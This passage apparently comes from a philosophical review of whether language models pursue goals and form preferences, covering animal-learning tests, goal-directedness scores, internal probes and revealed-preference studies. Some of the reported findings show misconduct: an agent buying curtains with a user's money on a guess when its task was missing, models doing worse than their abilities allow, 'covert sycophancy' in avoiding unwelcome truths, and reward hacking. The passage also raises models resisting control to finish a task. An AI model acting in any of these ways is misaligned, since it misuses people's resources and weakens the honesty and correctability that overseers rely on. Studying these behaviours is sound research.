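Other writers think it matters where an agent's ends come from. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, hold that an action performed on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to that person's mental states. A nurse who carries out a doctor's instructions may be less than fully autonomous by this standard, but she is still an agent. Wilson and colleagues also model agency mathematically, treating preferences as probabilities assigned to favoured observations. A designer can set those probabilities, so an agent in their model can have preferences that someone else supplied.

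Functionalists can also reply that the origin of a goal may make no difference to how a system pursues it. Suppose two manufacturers produce heating-control networks with identical weights. One manufacturer intended its network's trade-off between warmth and cost, and the other got the same trade-off by accident. The two networks will behave identically in identical circumstances. Yet on the strong reading of "forms preferences", only the network with the accidental trade-off has formed a preference. The strong reading therefore depends partly on a system's history, so it is not purely functional.

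This reply succeeds against any view that makes agency depend on origin alone. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) similarly argue in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* that a goal's origin does not by itself determine whether it has become the agent's own. The reply is less effective against Barandiaran and colleagues, because whether failure damages a system is a fact about how the system works now. A functionalist could include that fact in a definition. The fact would help explain why anything matters to the system, but it would explain little about how well the system plans or how hard it is to stop.

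Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of self-made norms may be an intended safety feature, since an agent that can create its own norms can also revolt. This offers only limited reassurance, because a system without such norms may still resist control just to finish an assigned task.

### What could distinguish a system's own ends from supplied ones

Ordinary use reveals little, because a system's own ends and its instructions will often recommend the same action. Yoshizawa and Kanai propose testing commitments that arose in earlier interactions, when no current instruction mentions them and keeping them has a cost. Suppose the language model that runs the boiler promised a lodger in January to keep the back bedroom at 18 °C, and the scaffold saved a note of the promise. In March the owner asks for lower bills and doesn't mention the bedroom. An experimenter could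 then proceed as follows:

1. See whether the system still pays to heat the bedroom.
2. Delete the note from a copy of the system. If the copy stops heating the room, the commitment was affecting the choice.
3. Edit the note in another copy so that a different agent made the promise. If this copy heats the room anyway, something more general than a commitment of its own is probably responsible.
4. Tell the original system that the lodger has moved out. A system that holds the commitment for a reason should now drop it.

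Yoshizawa and Kanai expect many current language-model agents with memory to pass basic versions of such tests. But a saved promise, like the owner's request, is text in the model's context, so it may work as another instruction. Developers may also have trained the model to keep promises. Passing would therefore show that the end did not come from the owner's latest request, but someone could still have supplied it. To rule that out, an investigator would need records of the model's training. Even these may not be enough because, as Ward points out, a trained system doesn't always adopt the goal it was rewarded for.

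To test for the kind of ownership that Barandiaran and colleagues have in mind, an experimenter would let the system fail and see whether the failure affects it. A bacterium that doesn't find sugar starves, but a language model that gives a wrong answer runs exactly as before unless a person or a training program intervenes.

A harder case would be a language-model agent that had to earn the money for its own servers and would shut down if it ran out. Its existence would then depend on its own actions. People would still make the chips and supply the electricity, but animals also depend on things they don't produce. Whether such an agent had ends of its own would depend on whether its memory, earning and computing supported one another as a bacterium's processes do, or whether the threat of shutdown was just another rule its designers had imposed. Barandiaran and Almendros do not rule out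 that digital systems could one day develop genuine agency.

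## Do language models pursue goals or only react?

A heating controller that follows a fixed rule can behave exactly like one that plans, until something such as the price of electricity changes. Psychologists had the same difficulty telling reactions from the pursuit of goals in rats. A rat that presses a lever that delivers food may be trying to get the food, or it may be acting from habit, in which case being in the box triggers the press whether or not the rat wants food. This habit is a learned reaction, but in ordinary sessions it looks like the pursuit of a goal.

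### Two tests from animal psychology

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson used two tests, outcome devaluation and contingency degradation, to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. Devaluation makes the outcome worthless to the animal. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenters then let it have one of the two until it is full. After filling up on pellets, a goal-directed rat presses the lever less but keeps pulling the chain. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a harsher method, which pairs the pellets with an injection that makes the rat ill.

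The lever produces no food during the test. If it did, the rat might stop pressing only because each press now had an unpleasant result. Without that feedback, the rat has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it has since learned about the pellets.

Contingency degradation breaks the link between an action and its outcome but leaves the outcome as attractive as before. Suppose a minute of pressing brings a pellet with probability 0.2, and a minute without pressing brings nothing. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that a minute without pressing also brings one with probability 0.2. Pressing now makes no difference, and a goal-directed rat should stop. If free pellets become more likely than earned ones, pressing reduces the rat's food, and it should stop even sooner. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, reports that the goal-directed actions of people and animals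 are highly sensitive to such changes. The effect is selective, so free pellets should not stop a rat from pulling the chain for sugar.

The same animal can pass these tests early in training and fail them later. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create a habit, after which the rat keeps pressing for pellets it would refuse to eat. The predictability of the reward also seems to matter. In one experiment, a 30-second tone signalled when pressing could earn a pellet. Rats that earned one during every tone developed a habit, while rats that earned one during only about half the tones were still goal-directed after more than a thousand rewards. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing when the reward is entirely predictable.

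Neither result is conclusive by itself. *Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) points out that the two tests can confirm goal-directed control, but that researchers have no established test that confirms a habit. An animal might keep pressing because it never properly learned that the pellets had changed. Passing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an animal plans, either. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that an animal could pass by storing a summary of which states usually follow each action and attaching new values to those states. Changing where the actions lead can expose this shortcut because it makes the stored summary out of date.

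### Versions of the tests for language models

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reported a related experiment, using a two-stage task in which each first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another. If a rare transition leads to treasure, a habitual learner repeats its first choice because that choice was rewarded, while a planner switches because the other first choice leads to the treasure more often. GPT-3 behaved more like the planner, which is evidence that it used the structure of the task. However, the experiment did not test whether GPT-3 would change its choices if the treasure became worthless or were given to it regardless of what it chose.

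A more recent experiment comes closer to devaluation. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, stopped agents partway through household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept the record of what the agent had done so far. The instructions allowed the model to ask the user a question instead of acting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3 per cent of responses in the household tasks, 36.7 per cent in the science experiments and 94.6 per cent in online shopping.

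The record of earlier steps had a large influence on whether GPT-5.6-Sol acted. In the household tasks, the model acted in 99.7 per cent of responses when the record suggested a definite next step, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it, but in only 28.9 per cent when an object or destination still had to be chosen. This looks like a habit, since the situation prompts the action without a stated goal. However, the goal had been deleted, not made worthless, so the model could still have inferred it from the record, as a person holding a phone in front of a safe could reasonably infer what they had been asked to do.

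That defence is weaker when a model spends someone's money on a guess. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it had no stated goal, assumed that the user must have wanted grey curtains because the model itself had already selected grey, and bought them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged that the requirements were missing in 920 of its 960 actions in the shop. The language model that classified the responses judged that all 920 actions depended on the missing details.

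Liu and colleagues also ran a version that is harder to explain away, in which they replaced the task with a different one so that the next step in the original recording was now wrong. For example, the recorded step might be to select a blue product when the new task was to select a red one. They trained seven models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on recordings of completed tasks and tested them at several points during training. In most settings, the models took the outdated step more often as training went on, much as rats become less sensitive to devaluation with practice. One model correctly restated its new task, which was to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

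Liu and colleagues suggest that training on recordings rewards a model for predicting the next step, which it can often do from the previous steps alone. They tried penalising models whose predictions became less sensitive to a change of task. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the outdated steps and raised average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent. The insensitivity therefore depends at least partly on the training method. These models are much smaller than GPT-5.6-Sol, which was not included in this version of the test.

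Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, varied the value of the outcome directly. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies that a sponsor might fund, and used these choices to work out each model's ranking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, and were told that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under an instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could have written better.

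A rat that worked equally hard for food it liked and food it disliked would fail the devaluation test. A similar result is weaker evidence against goal pursuit in the models, because they had never seen good work bring about the promised outcome and had little reason to believe the offer. Their work did get worse when the prize was something harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work for which the prompt mentioned no prize. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this may be a trained reaction to harmful content rather than a judgement about consequences.

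The nearest equivalent to contingency degradation is the experiment in which Ye changed which group of tools worked without telling the agents. Ye compared each change with a control in which the same group kept working. When a group that had never worked became the only reliable one, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39 per cent of turns, compared with 80 per cent in the control. GPT-5.5 completed 87 per cent, compared with 98 per cent. The smaller model's persistence resembles a habit. But some tool always worked, so the agents had to find a new action, not discover that no action was needed.

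A full contingency test would provide the outcome whatever the agent did. Suppose the house whose boiler the language model controls is connected to a district heating network that keeps every room at 20 °C. A goal-directed system should stop burning gas once its readings show that the boiler makes no difference. To test devaluation, the owner could tell the system that she is moving out and no longer cares how warm the rooms are. In both tests, the experimenter would keep the old cues, including the cold mornings and the record of past heating commands.

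### Separating effort from ability

An agent that fails at a task may be pursuing the goal as well as it can. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues therefore define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has. They calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

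where each result is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17 cm. If a model's skill at measuring would let it average 16.8 cm, but it actually averages 16.35 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.35 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15) = 0.75. If it averaged 16.8 cm, it would score 1, even though the best pair averages 17 cm.

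Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's skill by asking it only to find the height of one block and recording its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The other tasks were to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, to build those towers despite random disruptions, and to do all this without being told the heights. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks from three to five.

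Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Averaging sixteen measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 to 0.2 cm, so taking fewer made the estimates less accurate. Most models then failed to choose the right blocks, so measuring less was not a sensible choice for them. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The extra length of the larger task did not explain the decline. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed.

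This is good evidence that some failures are not due to incapacity, since the same models had measured more carefully when they had nothing else to do. But the models may still have had goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and such aims compete with accurate measurement. A high number of measurements can also be misleading, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, which is closer to habit than diligence.

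All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and newer models that can complete much longer tasks have replaced them. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, although the method still applies. Ekne (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, reports a later but weaker measurement from the board game Risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of 32 games against three rivals and mentioned the final objective in 58.5 per cent of its written plans, while none of the others mentioned it in more than 3.1 per cent. But how often a model writes about its goal is a poor guide to how well it pursues it, since GPT-5.1 mentioned the objective in only 0.4 per cent of its plans and won six games, while Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned it in 3.1 per cent and won four.

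### The useless key

The grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues show that even perfect performance may not settle whether a model pursues goals. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, received the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model's mistakes depended on the difficulty of the route rather than the appearance of the grid.

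In some grids a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. Its success doesn't show that it fetched the key in order to open the door, because a system with the fixed rule "go to any key you see, then go to the goal" would also have succeeded every time.

Removing the door separates the two explanations, because the key is then useless. This is a small contingency test, although the model faced a new grid each time instead of learning that a familiar action had stopped working. A model following the fixed rule would have taken the key every time, while one that valued the key only for opening doors would have ignored it. The model took the key in 17 per cent of runs, so neither explanation fully accounts for its behaviour.

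In most runs the model adjusted to the missing door, and only about 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal. Most of those moves went towards the key, however, and Arghal and colleagues suspect that this tendency arises because the training text associates keys with progress in games. The tendency was clearer when the model had two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of those runs.

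### Plans inside the network

Arghal and colleagues looked for plans in the model's internal activity before and after it wrote out its reasoning, using probes that reconstructed the map and the model's upcoming moves. Before the reasoning, a probe correctly identified the contents of about 75 per cent of the squares. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even in the largest grids. After the reasoning, its accuracy in identifying the squares' contents fell to 60 per cent.

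After the model reasoned, its next move was easier to decode from its activity, but the map was harder to decode. A probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. From the activity before the reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The activity therefore contained a weak signal about moves several steps ahead, and the model seems to have narrowed its focus to the immediate choice as it reasoned. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found signs of models selecting later output before producing the words that lead up to it.

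The reconstructed maps can help to show whether a model made a wrong move because it was confused about the grid or because it wasn't pursuing the goal. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the agent and the goal had been where the probe placed them. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid. The figure probably overstates how many did, because a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, so the probe missed some information that the model used.

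A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model used the information by replacing some of its internal activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is much like showing it another grid, so the experiment doesn't identify a separate plan that controls the moves.

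Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that language models often chose a worse action when a better one could be identified from their internal activations. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen models in a simulated shop and in small grids where the agent could see only the neighbouring squares. They trained probes to recover the value of each available action, which in the grids meant how close it would bring the agent to the goal along the shortest known route. In the grids, GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse move in about 38 per cent of situations, and the probe identified the better move in nearly all of those. Across the three models, the model was wrong and the probe right in 34 to 58 per cent of grid situations and 40 to 44 per cent of shop situations.

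These agents often went back and forth between the same squares even though they had already seen what they needed to escape. The probes suggest that much of the information needed to work out the route was already present in the models' activity, so an inability to work it out may not explain the looping. Luo and colleagues then tried to get the models to use this information. Pushing a model's activity in the direction that the probe had learned to read had little consistent effect. Imitating how the activity naturally changes when one action becomes better than another, for instance when a blocked square becomes free, worked better. In the shop, this raised the average score of the larger Qwen model from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1.

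A model can contain information about future results without using it to choose, so finding that information does not establish that the model is goal-directed. Even a plan that controls behaviour would not be enough, because it may be a stored routine. A brain scan could in principle predict a long sequence of a pianist's finger movements, even if she learned it as a routine and no longer thinks about where it leads. To distinguish a plan from a stored routine, an experimenter would have to make the goal worthless or the actions useless and check whether the internal sequence changed before the behaviour did.

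### What each of the four views would accept

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as something that would adapt if its actions had different effects. Under this definition, the two animal tests are nearly decisive. Contingency degradation changes an action's effects, while devaluation changes the value of the result. A language model would pass if it stopped the action in both tests after having a chance to learn of the change, but continued with tasks that the change did not affect. The models that repeated outdated steps after more training did worse by this standard, even when they could restate the new task correctly.

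A follower of Dennett would ask which description best predicts what the model does next, preferably in situations not used to choose the description. In the grids without a door, "it is trying to reach the goal" predicts nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's moves, and "it also likes keys" accounts for many of the exceptions. By this test, that is enough for a fair degree of agency, whether or not the model has an internal plan. In the household tasks with no description, "it takes whatever step the record suggests" predicts GPT-5.6-Sol's behavior very well, and adding a goal improves the prediction little. A measure such as MEG could quantify these comparisons.

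Abel and colleagues hold that agency depends on the observer's choices, so they would not accept any result as decisive until the experimenter had said what the system was and what counted as its goal. Qwen3-8B may look rigid at the end of training, but the process that trained it would have produced different behaviour from different recordings. Whether taking the useless key is a mistake also depends on whether the goal is to reach a square or to play the game as people usually play it. Once the experimenter has made these choices, the tests give definite answers.

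Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to have ends of its own, and even a perfect record on these tests would not meet that standard. A rat's pellets lose their value because of a change in the rat, which is full or has been ill. In the experiments on language models, an outcome gained or lost value because a researcher edited some text, so a model that responded perfectly might only be serving whatever end the text supplied. An outcome that lost its value through a change in the system's own condition would be better evidence. For example, an agent that had to pay for its own servers might stop taking paid work once it had earned enough for the year, without anyone having told it to.

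## Are a model's stable choices preferences it has formed?

Even if a system stops pursuing an outcome once that outcome becomes worthless, someone else may have given it the goal. To count as preference-forming, the system must come to rank options in ways that nobody specified. Researchers look for such rankings by offering a language model many pairs of options and recording its choices. The results can support three claims of increasing strength: that the choices are consistent, that they reflect a preference about what the options describe, and that the model formed this preference instead of getting it from its developers.

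A program that always picks the option whose description comes first alphabetically is consistent, but it has no preference about what the options contain, and rewording the descriptions would reverse many of its choices. A model that reliably declines to explain how to make poison has a preference in the sense of a stable disposition, but its developers probably trained it to have that preference.

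### How paired choices become a ranking

Tests of consistency usually look for cycles, and a chooser that has none is transitive. Suppose a program that books holidays prefers Lisbon to Madrid, Madrid to Rome and Rome to Lisbon, and will pay €10 for each improvement. If it starts with a ticket to Lisbon, it will pay a trader €10 to swap that for Rome, €10 to swap Rome for Madrid, and €10 to swap Madrid for Lisbon. The program then has its original ticket and €30 less, and the trader can start again, in what economists call a money pump.

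Some cycles will occur by chance. The three pairwise choices among three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a chooser that tossed a coin each time would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of cases.

The Bradley-Terry model turns paired choices into a score for each option. The probability of choosing option i over option j depends only on the difference between their scores:

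P(i over j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(score of i − score of j) ÷ 400))

This version uses the Elo scale, as chess ratings do. Two options with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being chosen. For a gap of 600 points, 10^(−1.5) is about 0.032, so the higher-scoring option has about a 97 per cent chance of being chosen. The method assumes that the choices reflect a single ranking, and it produces scores even for a chooser that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Researchers therefore have to count such cycles separately, or check whether the scores predict choices that were not used to calculate them.

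### Preferences that models state

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two possible events at a time, answering only "A" or "B". The 500 events included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

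Larger models were more decisive and more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triads were cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. As models grew, scores fitted to some of their choices also predicted the rest better. In more capable models, the score for a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average score of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

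This is strong evidence of consistency, since random choices would have produced at least 25 times as many cycles. It is weaker evidence of preference, because the models never received what they chose. Stated preferences can also contradict each other. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet it may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly.

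### When models must do the task they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers. Each model had to name the task it chose on the first line of its response and then do that task, so the choice had a consequence.

In one experiment, models chose between a batch of work and one twice as large, for instance 20 or 40 temperatures to convert from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Because a model might just prefer short jobs, Wang and colleagues compared tasks with the same output length. Models usually picked the smaller batch more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. This gap grew with general capability, with a correlation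 of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. The correlation was 0.58 among the nine that don't reason, which could be due to chance.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most were real questions from the website Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Wang and colleagues added a "leisure" category by letting models choose what to write about, then having a language model write questions that would elicit similar writing. An essay on mycology, for example, became a casual question about what was so special about fungi. Nearly every model ranked leisure questions first, often by hundreds of points. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements came near the bottom, and the gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points.

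The leisure result shows that models choose questions that lead to the kind of text they write when left alone, so two measures agree. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 free essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were among the favourite topics. One would expect a preference to show up in both of these very different situations. But a language model wrote all the leisure questions while people wrote all the others, so a liking for machine-written text could explain part of the gap. The instructions to imitate Quora's messy style reduce that risk but do not remove it.

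Wang and colleagues also estimated how particular features of a question affected its chance of being chosen, holding other features constant. The last column below shows each score as the chance that a model would choose a question with the feature over an otherwise identical question at the reference level.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
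| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy", because a model can avoid questions that call for bad news without flattering anyone. The main analysis used each model's own labels for the questions' features. These labels agreed only moderately across models, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

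In the third experiment, models chose among professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest, and real estate lowest. Models agreed less about sectors than about categories of question, with a median correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for questions. Anthropic had earlier reported similar choices in its own models. According to the company's assessment of Claude 4, quoted in Daily Nous (2025), the model avoided potentially harmful activities and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical interactions.

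These are revealed preferences in the sense that the model carries out what it chooses, but it may not have to give anything up to do so. A person who picks the longer list spends an afternoon on Roman numerals, while a model produces more text and has nothing else to do with the time. A model's preferences also don't always affect how well it works. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote no better when a favoured outcome was at stake.

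### Position, wording and permission to abstain

Many of the models also favoured an option because of its position. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias by adding a bonus for the first option to the Bradley-Terry formula. For Llama 3.3 70B choosing between professional tasks, the bonus was 964 points, so it would pick the first of two equally good options 257 times as often as the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points towards the second option. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost none, and models that reason before answering generally had smaller biases.

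The reported scores exclude position bias, but the counts of cycles include it. When the order of the options is random, a model that always picks the first one is choosing at random, so it will produce many cycles. In the choices between questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the six most position-biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank-based correlation fell to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, the correlation without the biased models was only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the full figures because a chooser swayed by position is incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair if the claim is about coherence, but if it is about preferences, the trend may partly reflect only that better models pay attention to both options.

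Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models menus of investments described by expected return and risk. They point out that a language model assigns a score to every possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities, much as the Bradley-Terry formula does. Any model that answers "A" or "B" therefore has something like a utility for each answer, even if the question is nonsense. The important question is whether these scores follow the same pattern from one menu to the next.

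Buchanan and Foster derived six tests from economic theory. The models did perfectly or nearly so on three of them: they preferred an investment that was better on both return and risk, responded smoothly to gradual changes, and ranked investments transitively. They did worst on two others. Moving an investment to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a clearly worse third investment, which should have been irrelevant, could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These changes mostly affected the strength of preferences rather than their order, so they alter choices when two options are nearly equal. Every model was risk-averse, but to different degrees.

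The gap between what models say and what they choose was larger in medical decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models patient descriptions and asked them to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked for the probability that the patient had the disease. From both answers, an observer can infer how bad the model treats each mistake as being. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed disease 4 and deferring 0.5. If the probability of disease is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At a probability of 0.6, it should diagnose, because the expected loss from diagnosing falls to 0.4.

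The costs that best fitted a model's decisions accounted for 61 to 82 per cent of them, depending on the model. The costs that models stated themselves accounted for only 24 to 60 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, since Yamin and colleagues chose them to match those same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to match. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which matched its fitted costs in 82 per cent of cases and its stated costs in 24 per cent.

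Models were much more consistent when the prompt included a probability. When GPT-5 with more reasoning was given its own earlier estimate, its choices matched its fitted costs in every case. But adding the probability also changed the fitted costs and made models more reluctant to defer. A model can therefore be almost perfectly coherent under each of two wordings but have different preferences depending on the wording. Since a preference has to be stable across situations, these choices only partly qualify as preferences.

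A model's measured preferences also depend on which answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 models ranked sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and in 3,000 moral dilemmas. The paper calls the choices in the dilemmas revealed preferences, although the models only said what they would do. When models had to pick a side every time, the two rankings sometimes agreed. Agreement rose sharply when models could answer "depends" or declare a tie in the abstract comparisons, with the correlation for one large Llama model going from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas too brought the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

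Some models abstained from nearly every dilemma, and Mahajan and colleagues left abstentions out, so few choices remained from which to build a ranking. The collapse therefore doesn't mean that the models acted against their stated values, but it does suggest that forcing a choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. Wang and colleagues never let a model decline both options in their experiments. A small difference in their scores may therefore come from choices the model would have declined, but a gap of 600 points is unlikely to arise that way.

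### Choosing goals when nobody assigns one

When a model chooses between two tasks, someone else has already narrowed its options. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) came closer to observing models set their own goals. They used a game in which the player, an apprentice alchemist, picks one of six potions to brew, then guesses which ingredients to add and in what order. Some recipes have two ingredients and others have four. Players learn only whether each attempt worked. After 144 attempts at potions of their choice, they take a surprise test on all six. The researchers compared 175 people with five models, each of which played 50 times.

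People gradually learned the recipes and then tended to rehearse them in cycles, although nobody paid them to learn more than one. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B more often found one recipe that worked and kept brewing that potion. These two models succeeded more often than people during the game, but their performance fell sharply in the test. GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all chose the easier potions more often than people did. Most models tended to choose the first potion on the list, and different runs of the same model varied little. Asking models to behave like human participants, or to reason step by step, changed the results only modestly.

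Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It chose easy potions about as often as people did, explored enough to score almost perfectly on the recipes it could practise, and sometimes rotated through its goals. Even so, it spread its choices less evenly than people did.

A system can have preferences without behaving like a person, and brewing one potion a hundred times is a very stable choice. But the game casts doubt on whether the standard behind that choice was the model's own. Developers reward models for succeeding at tasks, and a model that keeps repeating a success behaves as though its goal were to see the message "it worked". Molinaro and colleagues describe the pattern as a sign of reward hacking, which means exploiting whatever earns positive feedback. People weren't told to learn the recipes either, yet many of them acted as if they wanted to.

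### Desires or role-play

Some philosophers think stable, predictable choices are enough for a system to have desires. Interpretationism, a relative of Dennett's intentional stance, holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue on this basis that language models have desires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) presents a related argument about a model that introduces a new name and uses it to refer to something. This is easier to explain by describing what the model intends than by describing its computations, and an interpretationist would count that as direct evidence that the intentions are real. The same reasoning applies to the choices between tasks, since "it avoids tedious work" is short and predicts what many models will do with a list of words they have not yet seen.

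Interpretationists struggle to say which desires to attribute to a model when a change of wording changes its choices. Dung and Thormann (2026) use the term "inflationists" for people who give mental states a key role in explaining models' success. These include interpretationists and people with more demanding theories. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, for instance, Goldstein and Levinstein consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

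The rival reading is that a model that appears to want something is playing a character who wants it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed this way of speaking so that people could describe chatbots in ordinary psychological words without attributing human characteristics that the models lack. Shanahan adds that a model may play a distribution of characters at once instead of a single one. If this reading is right, an aversion to sorting words belongs to the character rather than the model. Imperial College London's *Large Language Models*, which summarises the position, allows that future changes to the systems could gradually justify speaking of beliefs more literally.

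In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found evidence that bears on both readings. They recorded which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B chose to complete, scored the tasks based on these choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores from the models' internal activity. Its predictions for new tasks had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 with the actual scores. In Gemma, the researchers then took the pattern that the probe had found, strengthened it while the model processed one task's description, and weakened it while the model processed the other's. Depending on the direction of the change, Gemma chose a given task about 1 or 99 per cent of the time. A random change of the same size had no effect.

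Something inside Gemma therefore works like an evaluation and helps cause the choice, which counts against the idea that the choices are only a surface pattern in the text. But the evaluation depended on the persona. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe now scored harmful tasks above harmless ones. Strengthening the same internal pattern controlled the choices of all six other personas the researchers tried. They looked for a set of preferences that stayed the same beneath every persona and found no clear evidence of one.

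So different characters seem to share the model's machinery for preferring, while what the model prefers depends largely on which character is active. This fits the role-play reading of whose preferences they are and the inflationist reading of how they work. The two readings differ less in practice than they appear to. Developers train models to play a helpful assistant by default, and the assistant's preferences determine which task gets done whether or not they belong to an underlying agent. Someone who locates agency in the character, much as Chalmers locates it in threads of conversation, can call them the character's real preferences.

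### Whether training explains the preferences

Wang and colleagues go beyond both readings and argue that many of the preferences are "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Companies sell models to do tedious work and often reward them for doing it, so an aversion to it seems to run against training. A preference for contemplative essays has little to do with the coding and troubleshooting that developers emphasise, and nothing obvious in training would make a model dislike real estate.

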